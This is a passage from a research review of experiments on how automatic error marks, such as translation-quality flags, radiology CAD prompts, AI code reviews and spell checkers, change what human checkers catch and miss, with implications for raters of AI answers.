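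The errors that the researchers inserted and left unmarked gave a further sign that the translators were paying attention. The translators accepted 84 percent of GEMBA's marks in the document just before such an error and 73 percent in the document just after it. Alarms that fail to sound mainly weaken reliance, but here a miss seems to have weakened compliance too. A less obvious miss might not have.

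None of this shows how often the translators accepted a wrong mark. Measuring that requires planting marks on correct text, as Riley and colleagues did. They also had each professional edit three kinds of real marks, without saying where the marks came from. The table gives the percentage of marks that raters deleted, changed or left unchanged, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

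| Source of the marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater, earlier | 10.9 / 10.2 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 81.3 / 83.4 |
| Another professional | 25.3 / 20.9 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 61.9 / 67.3 |
| An automatic system | 28.7 / 24.9 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 48.0 / 47.5 |
| Fake marks on random words | 82.3 / 70.8 | 4.9 / 4.4 | 12.8 / 24.8 |

The raters clearly distinguished fake marks from the others. They deleted most of the fake marks and about a quarter of the automatic ones, close to the share that the translators in Zouhar and colleagues' experiment deleted. They also deleted about a tenth of their own earlier marks, so some deletions reflect ordinary inconsistency. They deleted automatic marks and another person's marks at surprisingly similar rates. The main difference is that they corrected the position, type or severity of automatic marks about twice as often as they did for another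 person's marks.

Riley and colleagues had expected the raters to keep almost none of the fake marks. They used one document per language and hid the fakes among the real marks of whichever rater had found the most errors. They gave each fake a random error type and rated it "major", so many must have looked odd, such as a serious mistranslation marked on a word that was obviously right. An AI marker's false flags are more likely to fall on passages that look doubtful, and raters may well keep more of those. If so, English–German raters could keep more than a quarter of them.

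A few raters accepted fakes in bulk, but a handful of planted marks would be enough for developers to catch them. If such a rater went undetected and judged a large share of the answers, they could distort training labels more than the average suggests.

Zouhar and colleagues found that two translators agreed much more when they edited the same automatic marks than when they worked without marks. The correlation between scores calculated from their marks rose from 0.33 to 0.67. The researchers acknowledge that most of this rise comes from the marks themselves, since two people who leave the same mark in place agree whether or not it is right. The scores that the translators assigned themselves also agreed more, at 0.53 compared with 0.38, but the same marks had influenced both people before they scored. With marks, the average score was about five points lower out of 100.

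Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the assisted raters with other professionals who had never seen the automatic marks and had gone over their own work twice. They measured how often the two groups agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the translations were equal. Automatic marks raised agreement from 59.8 to 63.2 percent in English–German, but only from 52.8 to 53.0 percent in Chinese–English. Raters with automatic marks also took less time than those starting from a blank page, by 2 percent in English–German and 12 percent in Chinese–English. The improvement in agreement is small, but it would not have appeared if the raters had simply accepted the systems' mistakes. Some of it presumably comes from the many errors the raters marked themselves rather than from better judgement of the passages already marked.

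### Edits inside and outside highlighted passages

Raters may also change a marked passage only because it is marked. To test for this, Sarti and colleagues checked how often translators who saw no highlights edited the passages that were highlighted for another group. If the highlights only point at real problems, both groups should change those passages about equally often. The table shows the percentage of the text that translators changed in each case. The figures for the remaining text are calculated from the ratios the researchers report.

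| Language and source of highlights | Highlighted passages, highlights visible | Same passages, no highlights | Remaining text, highlights visible | Same text, no highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 37 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Italian, trained model | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25 | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| Dutch, consensus | 26 | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Dutch, trained model | 24 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
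| Dutch, uncertainty | 20 | 22 | 8 | 12 |

The results differed between the two languages. Italian translators changed highlighted passages about twice as often when they could see the highlights, and they also changed the rest of the text more often. Dutch translators changed highlighted passages no more than their colleagues without highlights, and they changed the rest much less. The Dutch pattern fits the worry that marks draw effort away from unmarked text, while the Italian pattern looks more like highlights prompting more editing overall.

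Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but it seems at least as likely that a few translators' individual editing habits could explain the contrast between the languages. Each group had only three translators. The groups with highlights edited at similar rates in both languages, between 9 and 16 percent of the text. The contrast comes largely from the translators without highlights, who changed 5 percent of the text in Italian and 14 percent in Dutch.

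Other translators then marked the errors that remained in a sample of the finished texts. In Italian, the raw machine translation had 55 major errors on average. The group without highlights left 19, and the group with consensus highlights left 6. The groups with automatic highlights left 28 (trained model) and 42 (uncertainty), even though they changed more than twice as much text as the group without highlights. In Dutch, the group with uncertainty highlights left the fewest major errors, 18, while the groups with the other two kinds of highlights left more than the group without highlights.

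With groups this small, the ranking of the sources means little, but the Italian result does show that counting edits can be misleading. People who respond to highlights by changing the text may edit harmless words and miss a serious error nearby. So a developer who sees raters act on many marks can't conclude that the ratings have improved.

### The effort and opinions behind a verdict

People may also keep a mark because it is less work. Beck and colleagues tested this by requiring half of their online workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to choose "incorrect".

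Having to type a correction made workers more reluctant to disagree with the AI, whether or not it was wrong. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, and the two effects cancelled out. Accuracy was 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The abstract of the journal version of *Bias in the Loop* reports that these workers rejected fewer figures and let more errors through, but not that they rejected fewer correct figures.

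Whether such reluctance does harm depends on which kind of error matters most. When workers wrongly accept an AI figure, a mistake stays in the data. In an interface with pre-filled error marks, a rater who leaves a mark alone accepts that the passage is wrong. Deleting a false flag takes some effort, and adding a missed error takes more. If the effect Beck and colleagues found also occurs in these interfaces, raters will keep some false flags and, more seriously, leave out errors they half noticed.

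A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was small or the tables were hard. Whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong also had no clear effect. Beck and colleagues take this to mean that people did not form a lasting first impression of the AI, but workers who missed the early errors would have had no reason to trust it less.

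Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had filled in a survey about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more of its wrong figures and were less accurate overall, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results. Still, such differences could help explain why a few raters kept most of Riley and colleagues' fake marks.

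These experiments all used tasks with right answers, or at least expert ones, but many rating tasks have neither. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied labelling tasks in which several answers can be reasonable. They collected 7,000 labels from 350 crowd workers, using two datasets and suggestions from two language models. Workers with suggestions were no faster than those without, but they were more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly.

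Nobody can call those labels wrong, because the tasks have no single correct answer, but the suggestions still replaced some of the variety in people's opinions with the model's opinions. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to evaluate language models, the models appeared to perform significantly better. Choosing the better of two answers for RLHF involves both fact and opinion. A planted mark can show whether a rater checked a factual detail, such as a date. But whether an answer is too blunt or leaves out something important is partly a matter of opinion, and a rater who agrees with a mark on such a point may have been persuaded by it, with no test that could show whether this happened.

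## Targets missed outside the marks in image search

Few of the experiments on marked passages separately measured how people checked the surrounding text. Radiology researchers have measured more directly how people search the unmarked areas of images. They know where each tumour is, so they can mark some, leave others unmarked and count how many of each people miss.

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks possible signs of disease on a medical image with a circle, box or arrow. The radiologist still examines the image and makes the decision. CAD marks are suspicion marks, and their marker recall is what radiologists call the software's sensitivity. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, review research on CAD and note that the form of the marks had hardly changed in twenty years.

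### Inside and outside the circle

In *Perceptual enhancement of tumor targets in chest X-ray images*, Krupinski, Nodine and Kundel (1993) showed trainee radiologists chest X-rays, half of which contained a faint simulated tumour. Two short lines first marked where on the screen to look. The X-ray then appeared for a fifth of a second, too briefly for the eyes to move, with or without a circle around that spot. The trainees said whether the spot contained a tumour and how sure they were. The circle surrounded a tumour only half the time, so it gave no clue to the answer.

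The circle still improved trainees' accuracy. Accuracy was the chance that a trainee would rate an X-ray with a tumour as more suspicious than one without, where 0.5 is guessing. Trainees scored 0.61 with the lines alone and 0.77 with the lines and the circle. Those who searched the whole image for up to 15 seconds without guidance scored 0.50. In a separate eye-tracking test, 15 percent of fixations landed on the tumour with a circle and 8 percent without one.

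To find out why, Krupinski and colleagues blanked out part of the image around the spot. Without a circle, the trainees' false alarms fell from 43 to 29 percent when three-quarters of the surroundings were blanked out. With a circle, false alarms stayed at around 30 percent however much of the image remained. Like blanking, the circle apparently stopped nearby blood vessels and other distracting shapes from interfering.

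The last experiment tested whether marking a spot made trainees miss tumours outside it. The researchers placed a second tumour just outside the spot in half of the images, told the trainees that this could happen, and asked them to judge the inside and the outside separately. The table shows how often the trainees reported a tumour, in percent.

| | Without circle | With circle |
|---|---|---|
| Inside, tumour present | 59 | 81 |
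| Inside, no tumour | 44 | 36 |
| Outside, tumour present | 35 | 18 |
| Outside, no tumour | 16 | 15 |

With the circle on the image, trainees reported a tumour outside it almost as often when there was none there as when there was one. Tumours were equally common inside and outside the circle, so the share of all tumours that trainees found rose only from 47 percent without the circle to about 50 percent with it.

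The loss outside the marks is less certain than the gain inside them. Only four trainees took part. They found significantly fewer tumours outside the marks, but their accuracy score for that area fell only from 0.62 to 0.56, which could be chance.

### Good markers and poor ones

Real software marks tumours more often than chance, and its quality varies. Zheng and colleagues (2001), in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments*, had seven radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 120 cases. The images contained 57 masses and 38 clusters of microcalcifications, which are specks of calcium that can indicate cancer. Each radiologist read them with no marks and with four sets of marks. Each set marked either 90 or 50 percent of the masses and clusters, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

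The best set of marks, with high recall and few false flags, significantly improved the radiologists' performance. Their performance declined as the marks got worse, and they missed significantly more abnormalities in unmarked areas. False flags did more harm to the detection of masses, and low recall to that of microcalcifications.

The earlier worked examples of the detection formula kept u, the detection rate for unmarked errors, constant as marker recall changed. The 2001 results suggest that this overestimates how many targets people find with poor markers, which leave more targets unmarked and also make people worse at finding them. Strigini and colleagues worried about the opposite effect, that trust in a good marker would make people careless. Both effects could occur, since false flags could use up attention and trust could reduce it.

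A follow-up, *Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002), shows the effect of false flags more clearly. It had one radiologist ignore every marked region and report only abnormalities elsewhere. The radiologist found 76 percent of abnormalities when the images had no marks, but between 43 and 60 percent of the unmarked ones when other regions were marked. Part of this gap may exist because the unmarked abnormalities were harder to see. That is less likely to explain the further drop when false flags rose from 0.5 to 2 per image, since extra false flags should not change which abnormalities go unmarked. But the study had only one reader, and others may be better at ignoring marks.

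### Cancers that the software missed

The clearest evidence on missed cancers comes from a follow-up to a British trial of R2 ImageChecker, a CAD system with a reported recall of about 90 percent and an average of about two marks per case. In the trial, 50 film readers read mammograms from 180 women with and without the marks. The marks had no significant effect on how well the readers did. But the software left only about 16 of the 60 cancers unmarked, too few to show how readers respond when it misses a cancer.

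In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore put together 60 cases with many more software failures. Thirty were cancers. The software had marked ten of these correctly, marked only the wrong places in eleven, and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers from the trial saw the cases with the marks, and 19 others saw them without. Each decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

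| Cases | Number | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 10 | 81 | 90 |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong place | 11 | 53 | 66 |
| Cancer, no marks | 9 | 21 | 46 |
| Healthy, one or more marks | 12 | 92 | 87 |
| Healthy, no marks | 18 | 94 | 88 |

Of the 20 cancers that the software missed, readers without marks caught 57 percent and readers with marks caught 39 percent, about two-thirds of the unaided rate. The earlier table of invented figures assumed that marks cut detection in unmarked text to 60 percent of the unaided rate, so that assumption was not far-fetched.

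Some of the cancers may have been invisible. Six experienced readers reexamined the images, knowing where each cancer was, and from their comments the researchers judged that nobody could have detected six of the 30. With those six excluded, readers with marks still caught fewer of the unmarked cancers than readers without marks did (33 percent compared with 54), and fewer of the cancers with misplaced marks (55 percent compared with 67).

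The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results. The readers with marks also called back fewer healthy women, so they may have been more reluctant to call anyone back. A rough check uses signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It converts percentages to a scale on which a general change in readiness moves every row by about the same amount. On that scale, the two groups differ by 0.3 to 0.4 in four of the rows, but by 0.7 for cancers with no marks. This suggests that reluctance could account for most of the difference on cancers with misplaced marks, but only part of the difference on cancers with no marks.

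In Alberdi and colleagues' figures, readers missed 47 percent of the cancers with misplaced marks and 79 percent of those with no marks. Kneusel and Mozer reverse this result in their review, where they write that highlighting the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as highlighting nothing.

The readers had some reason to find an unmarked case reassuring. In the earlier trial, a third of all cases were cancers, but among unmarked cases the share was between one in twelve and one in four. In the new set, the share among unmarked cases was one in three, and not all the readers noticed that the software had become less reliable. Of the ten who filled in a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

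Taplin and colleagues had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without software, which avoided comparing different groups of readers. Patient Care, a publication for doctors, reports that when the software left a visible lesion unmarked, the radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when reading without it. Overall, they caught 63.2 percent of cancers without the software and 62 percent with it, so the effect barely showed in the average.

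### Marks shown at once or after a first reading

Software can show its marks as soon as the image appears, which radiologists call concurrent use, or only after the radiologist has finished a first reading, which they call second-reader use. *Detection and classification performance levels of mammographic masses* (Zheng, Swensson and colleagues, 2004) compared the two. According to Kneusel and Mozer's review, marks had little effect when they followed a first reading. When they appeared with the image, radiologists did worse both at finding masses and at judging whether they were malignant, mainly because they missed more unmarked masses.

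This suggests that a complete first look protects against misses in unmarked areas, but only if people actually complete it. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, suggested that readers may search less thoroughly the first time because they know that marks will follow, and tested this in an experiment with non-experts. Alberdi and colleagues' results also call for caution. They reused the trial's instructions, which told readers to look at the films in the normal way before consulting the marks, yet the readers with marks caught fewer cancers. Nobody checked whether readers followed the instruction, and those who did may have spotted something doubtful, then dropped it when they saw that the software had not marked it.

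### A search task with eye tracking

Drew and colleagues (2012) studied the problem outside the clinic. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls on a background of cloudy noise that resembled the texture of a mammogram. Simulated software marked 75 percent of the targets and also marked some places with no target. Kneusel and Mozer report that, when the noise hid the letters well, the marks improved detection of marked targets and reduced detection of unmarked ones, and that eye tracking showed that people searched a smaller area.

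Drew told the radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images*, that the gains and losses roughly balanced, leaving no net benefit. By the detection formula, with three-quarters of the targets marked (a recall of 0.75), the loss per unmarked target was about three times the gain per marked one, so a gain of 5 percentage points on marked targets cancels a loss of 15 points on the rest. Estimated recall is lower for Zhang and colleagues' sampling procedure (0.61) and much lower for automatic translation marks (about 0.3), so if raters behaved like Drew's participants, either kind of mark would leave them worse off overall.

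### Why people miss unmarked targets

A narrower search is the best supported explanation for these misses, because Krupinski and colleagues' last experiment excludes the main alternatives. The image disappeared after a fifth of a second, so nobody could stop looking early. Tumours were as common outside the circle as inside it, and trainees missed outside tumours just as often whether or not they had reported one inside. The circle probably kept their attention mostly inside it, even though they knew they had to judge both areas. The radiologist who tried to ignore the marks in Poller and colleagues' study had a similar difficulty.

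People may also stop searching too soon. They then cover less of the image, so a smaller search area in an eye-tracking record does not by itself show that marks have narrowed attention. Viewing time helps distinguish the two, because narrowed attention shifts time from unmarked to marked areas, while stopping early reduces total time. Drew's participants spent much more time on marked areas and less on others, which looks more like narrowed attention.

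There is separate evidence that marks can make people stop searching early. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, attribute this to cues that are relevant to the task. If they are right, a marker that is usually correct will encourage early stopping more than one people have learned to ignore. They also point out that people don't clearly remember where they have already looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* cites an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and were then no better than chance at marking where their own eyes had been. People who can't recall which areas they have covered have to stop when they feel they have done enough, and checking all the marks could give them that feeling.

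Radiologists have also long suspected that readers who find one abnormality tend to overlook a second, a habit known as satisfaction of search. A correct mark could cause this by making the first abnormality easy to find. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search* (2007), 16 observers read 57 chest X-rays, half of which showed abnormalities of various kinds, to test whether marks on simulated tumours would reduce the problem. The marks made observers less willing to report the other abnormalities, perhaps because they searched for them less. But satisfaction of search cannot explain why Krupinski and colleagues' trainees missed tumours outside the marks when they had found none inside them.

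*The message matters* (2024) summarises laboratory research in which people miss a larger share of targets as targets become rarer, and cites evidence that this also happens to expert mammographers at work. When software marks most of the targets, targets become rarer in the unmarked areas. If five women in every thousand screened have cancer and the software marks 90 percent of the cancers, only one woman in 2,000 has a cancer that the software missed, and a reader may go months without seeing one.

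The same arithmetic applies to text, though less severely. In Zhang and colleagues' data, about one claim in five was wrong overall, but only one in twelve unflagged claims was. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) notes that cancers typically appear in fewer than 1 percent of cases, so errors in unflagged claims are much more common than the cancers a mammographer looks for. Rarity would matter more for raters who check the output of a very accurate model with a very good marker.

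Narrowing and satisfaction of search do not easily explain the cancers missed on unmarked images in Alberdi and colleagues' study, because those images had no mark to attract attention or lead to a first find. Early quitting and an expectation that unmarked cases are healthy could both explain the misses. The researchers also suggest that readers may have seen the abnormality but judged it harmless because it was unmarked, in which case telling them to look harder would not have helped.

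Other evidence suggests that people often miss targets even when they look at them. Krupinski and colleagues describe earlier eye-tracking work in which radiologists had looked directly and at length at about 65 percent of the tumours they missed. They spent an average of 2.4 seconds on areas with missed tumours, compared with 0.5 seconds on areas without a tumour and 2.8 seconds on tumours they reported. They had evidently noticed something and then rejected it, but a researcher relying only on eye tracking would count those areas as checked.

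### Marks in practice

Laboratory sets contain far more cancers than a screening centre sees, and radiologists in the laboratory know that no patient depends on their answers. The large clinical study by Lehman and colleagues covered practising radiologists, which makes it an important check on the laboratory results. Kneusel and Mozer report that it also found no improvement in the accuracy of mammography on any measure. This result does not show that the marks did harm in unmarked areas, because the average would be the same if radiologists had ignored the marks or if their gains and losses had cancelled out.

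In some experiments, radiologists found more cancers with marks, even when the software missed many. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* used 120 earlier mammograms, including 31 from women whose cancer was discovered only after a screening that found nothing. The software marked the cancer site in 16 of the 31. Nineteen radiologists identified cancer in 42 percent of their readings of the cancer cases with marks, compared with 32 percent without, and 17 of them did better with marks. Screening had already missed these cancers, so the marks could improve detection more than they would on easy cases.

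However, the same radiologists also called back more women without cancer, 24 percent instead of 17. Signal detection theory combines the two callback rates into d′, a measure of how well readers tell cancers from healthy cases, and it barely changed, from about 0.50 to 0.51. The marks seem to have made the radiologists more willing to call women back but no better at telling who had cancer. In screening, that may still be worthwhile, because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

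In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers were more likely to call back healthy women when the software had drawn larger marks. The size itself may not have caused these decisions, because the software may have drawn larger marks around features that looked more suspicious anyway.

Much less is known about how marks from newer AI systems affect search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* notes that many studies of chest X-ray software report changes in accuracy and reading time, but few measure how marks change the way radiologists search. It warns that concurrent marks may alter the search from the start. Its measures include the time before the eyes first reach the abnormality, the length of the gaze path, and how much of the area of interest the reader covers. These would show when readers neglect parts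 of an image, which an average accuracy score can hide.

A better marker would leave fewer unmarked targets and so reduce the damage they cause. But if relevant cues cause early quitting, people may search the rest of the image less well as the marker improves. The detection formula does not predict which effect will be larger. Kneusel and Mozer address this by varying the strength of the highlight with the software's confidence, so that the display no longer divides the image into two clear categories.

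### From images to text

Neglect of unmarked areas could be better or worse in text than in X-rays. A radiologist can search an image in any order and easily lose track of which parts are finished. A rater reads an answer more or less from top to bottom, passes the unmarked sentences on the way to the marked ones, and can tell from their place on the page how far they have read. Skipping a paragraph is therefore more likely to be a choice than an oversight, so a guideline that forbids it has a better chance of working. Code reviewers read in a less orderly way, because they often jump between a function and the places where the program uses it.

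If raters do quit early, the errors they miss should mostly come after the last mark in an answer, whereas the areas left unsearched in an image may be anywhere. Experimenters could test this by inserting the same error before the first mark for some raters and after the last mark for others.

Attention also works differently over a page of text. Krupinski and colleagues' trainees kept their eyes on the spot the two lines indicated, so they could notice a tumour outside it only with their peripheral vision. A rater can't notice a wrong date that way, because they have to read the words and usually have to know or look up the right date. So a rater who skims has almost no chance of catching some errors, but one who reads every line may still catch few of them.

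The biggest difference is that a tumour is in one place, whereas raters can find some errors in an answer only by comparing distant passages. Mammographers also compare images, since each case contains two views of each breast, but the experiments above counted targets that had a location. They provide little evidence about errors that span passages, and marks could harm the detection of those errors more than the tumour results suggest.

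## Errors missed outside the marks in text and code

Marks on an image narrow the area people search, so they miss more targets elsewhere. Readers of text and code may behave differently, and few researchers have planted errors outside the marks and counted the misses. The closest evidence comes from code review and from proofreading with a spell checker. A larger experiment on sorting documents is less direct, but it varied the quality of the marks, so it gives some idea of how that quality affects reading.

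### Highlights for sorting documents

Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, asked crowd workers one question about each document. Some workers read scientific abstracts and decided whether the study involved people aged 60 or over, or whether it involved technology for online social interaction. Others read Amazon reviews and decided whether the product was a book. The pages had highlighted passages as support marks, with a note that these might help.

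The researchers collected highlights from crowd workers and judged each one useful if it could help a reader reach the right answer, or useless if it gave no relevant information or pointed to the wrong answer. In the first experiment, 1,337 other workers each saw one of six versions. Four versions had useful highlights on 0, 33, 66 or 100 percent of the documents and useless ones on the rest. The fifth combined all the highlights collected for each document and shaded a word more strongly the more people had highlighted it. The sixth had no highlights.

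Useful highlights did not make workers significantly more accurate than no highlights on any of the three questions. On the question about books, median accuracy was 94 percent with or without them. But workers on that question whose highlights were useful only a third of the time were less accurate than every other group, including the one without highlights. On the question about technology, workers with only useless highlights were less accurate than those with only useful ones.

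Good highlights made workers faster. Workers took a median of 9.5 seconds per Amazon review when all the highlights were useful, compared with 15.6 seconds without highlights. Highlights saved the most time in a second experiment, in which 255 workers judged long abstracts on the technology question, with useful highlights on 83 percent of the abstracts. When each page held six abstracts, highlights cut the median decision time by 44 percent, from 23.4 seconds to 13.1. Median accuracy was 67 percent with or without highlights.

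Workers who are equally accurate in little more than half the time have presumably read less of the text, but the researchers didn't observe this because they recorded only when workers clicked on an answer. One clue is that in the first experiment, workers who had highlights on the technology question spent less time on long abstracts than on short ones, although the long ones had more than twice as many characters. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people rely more on highlights as documents get longer.

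Some of the time saved may also come from who took part. With six abstracts on a page, 23 percent of the workers assigned to the version without highlights went ahead with the job, compared with 41 percent of those with highlights. The workers who stayed without highlights were probably more committed and may have read more slowly and carefully than the average worker, which would exaggerate the time saved by highlights and hide any gain in accuracy from them.

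Skipping text made sense in this task because a single sentence can show whether a review is about a book. Any sentence in an AI answer may contain an error, so a rater who cut their time by 44 percent by skipping text would leave part of the answer unchecked.

### Why useless highlights beat mostly useless ones

Workers whose highlights were never useful decided faster than those whose highlights were useful a third of the time. On the technology question they were the fastest group, with a median of 18.5 seconds, compared with 32.5 seconds for workers without highlights.

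Ramírez and colleagues think that these workers soon learned that the highlights were no help, ignored them and looked at other parts of the document. Workers who saw a mixture of helpful and unhelpful highlights could not trust or ignore them all, so they presumably had to judge each one.

This explains why workers were faster with useless highlights than with a mixture, but not why they were faster than workers with no highlights. A worker who ignores the highlights and reads the rest should need about as long as one who has no highlights, yet these workers needed 43 percent less time. They may have read less, perhaps because a misleading highlight gave them a quick answer. They were also less accurate on this question than the group that had only useful highlights, which fits this explanation better.

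The scores for different kinds of highlight on the technology question partly support both accounts. Workers without highlights had an F1 score of 0.72. Workers with irrelevant but harmless highlights scored between 0.68 and 0.70, so they must have found most of what they needed in the unmarked text. When the highlight pointed to the wrong answer, the score fell to 0.33 if all highlights were useless and to 0.18 if two-thirds were. Many of these workers apparently accepted the highlight without reading enough to correct it. The scores aren't directly comparable, because they come from different sets of documents, and abstracts that attract misleading highlights may be harder to classify anyway.

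If the pattern carries over to rating, a marker that is right a third of the time could be worse than one that raters learn to ignore. Real markers could easily be about that accurate. In a third experiment, Ramírez and colleagues generated highlights with three algorithms, and between 18 and 62 percent of the highlights were useful, depending on the algorithm and the question. These highlights did not make workers more accurate either. The algorithms date from 2019 or earlier, and current language models would probably do better.

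### Code review that starts from an AI review

Code review is closer to rating, because the reviewer is looking for errors and the marks show where an error is suspected. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 professional developers, with an average of 11 years of programming experience, to review small Java or Python programs such as a maze generator, a stopwatch and a game of tic-tac-toe. They had planted 48 issues across twelve versions of these programs, including duplicated code, overly long functions, misleading documentation and logic bugs.

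Each developer was due to review three programs, each under a different condition. In the manual condition, they started without an existing review. In the automated condition, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the complete condition, they started from a review that named every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers it was generated automatically, to see how people would treat a tool that missed nothing.

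The developers worked in an ordinary code editor. One plug-in stored their comments and the lines each comment referred to, and another, Tako, logged actions such as opening, switching and editing files. The researchers analysed 24 reviews per condition. The table gives averages per review unless marked otherwise, and the third row is calculated from the others.

| | Manual | ChatGPT's review supplied | Complete review supplied |
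|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that the reviewer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues that the reviewer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes spent | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

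ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that manual reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues that ChatGPT named averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments suggested explaining code that was already clear. In another program, it missed a bug that made the conversion to hexadecimal use base 8 instead of 16. Developers who started from ChatGPT's reviews found no more of the planted issues, which were the more serious ones, than developers who reviewed the code manually.

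The supplied reviews did not save time. Developers with a complete review spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for manual reviewers, because they had to understand and check what they had received. The differences in time could be due to chance, and confidence did not differ significantly either. The confidence rating covered the whole review, so it does not separately measure how much the developers trusted code without comments.

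### Did the reviewers stop searching?

Tufano and colleagues conclude that a supplied review makes developers concentrate on the places mentioned in it and overlook others. They inferred this from where people commented, because they had no record of where people looked. Reviewers in all three conditions each commented on a similar number of lines, but those with a supplied review tended to choose the same lines as each other. Some of this overlap would have occurred however carefully they read the rest of the program, because everyone who reviewed a program in the same condition received the same comments and kept most of them.

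The number of issues that reviewers added is more informative, and it does not show a clear drop in effort. Manual reviewers found about two of the average four planted issues per program, along with between five and six others. Reviewers given the complete review kept the four planted issues and added 5.6 others, almost exactly the same number, so they continued looking even though the review covered every planted issue. Reviewers given ChatGPT's review added only 4.7, but ChatGPT had probably already named some of the issues they would otherwise have found themselves.

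The planted issues that ChatGPT missed are a better test, but the result is ambiguous. ChatGPT's reviews named 42 percent of the planted issues on average. With a recall of 0.42 and total detection of 0.50, the detection formula from the first section gives a detection rate of only about 14 percent on the rest for reviewers who kept every planted issue ChatGPT named. This figure is rough because it combines an average with a median. On their own, reviewers found 50 percent of all the planted issues.

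The fall from 50 to 14 percent would indicate severe neglect if all the issues were equally hard to find, but ChatGPT may have named the issues that people notice anyway. If manual reviewers would have found every one of those, they must have found about 14 percent of the rest to reach 50 percent overall. In that case, the fall happened because the issues outside ChatGPT's comments were harder to find, not because its reviews made people neglect them.

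The experiment could settle this by showing how often the manual reviewers, who examined the same programs with the same planted issues, found the issues that ChatGPT missed. Tufano and colleagues pool all planted issues in their comparison, whether or not ChatGPT named them. They have published their data, so someone could separate the two groups, although with 24 reviews per condition the answer might still be uncertain.

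### One comment from a colleague

Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, made the missing comparison, with a single review comment instead of a full review. They gave 85 developers a code change to review. Some saw an earlier reviewer's comment pointing out one bug, and the others saw the same code without it. The code also contained another bug of the same type and one of a different type. The researchers expected the comment to help people find the similar bug and distract them from the different one.

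Spadini and colleagues compared four bugs across two code changes. The comment affected the detection of only one. When it pointed out a missing check for an empty value, which reviewers often don't think about, developers were much more likely to find a second missing check elsewhere. They were no less likely to find bugs of a different type. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and do not distract reviewers from other bugs.

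Both groups were looking for the same bugs, so difficulty cannot explain this result, but sample size might. If the developers were divided evenly, each group had only about 21 people, too few to rule out a moderate loss. Still, on a separate psychological test, about 70 percent of the participants were prone to availability bias, the tendency to be swayed by whatever comes to mind most easily. If comments strongly distracted reviewers, the effect should have appeared in this group.

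When a colleague comments on one line, reviewers can infer little about whether the colleague checked the rest. An AI review that lists nine issues in a program of a few hundred lines looks more like a complete inspection, so reviewers may have more reason to stop there.

### Proofreading with a spell checker

A spell checker underlines words that aren't in its dictionary, so it can't flag a correctly spelled word in the wrong place, such as "their" for "there". *Use of Spellcheck in Text Production by College Students with Dyslexia* (O'Rourke, Connelly and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2001 test in which the checker in Microsoft Word 97 left 20 percent of 577 misspellings unflagged for this reason.

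In an experiment published in 2005, Dennis Galletta and his colleagues asked 65 students to edit a one-page business letter in Word, with the spelling and grammar checker on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the software underlined, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it underlined by mistake. The researchers also divided the students into stronger and weaker groups by their verbal scores on university admissions tests.

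With the software on, students caught more of the errors it underlined, and the weaker group caught up with the stronger one. For errors the software missed, the stronger students did far better than the weaker ones with it off. With it on, they left about twice as many of these errors uncorrected and did no better than the weaker group. Both groups also spoiled more of the correct passages when the software had underlined them.

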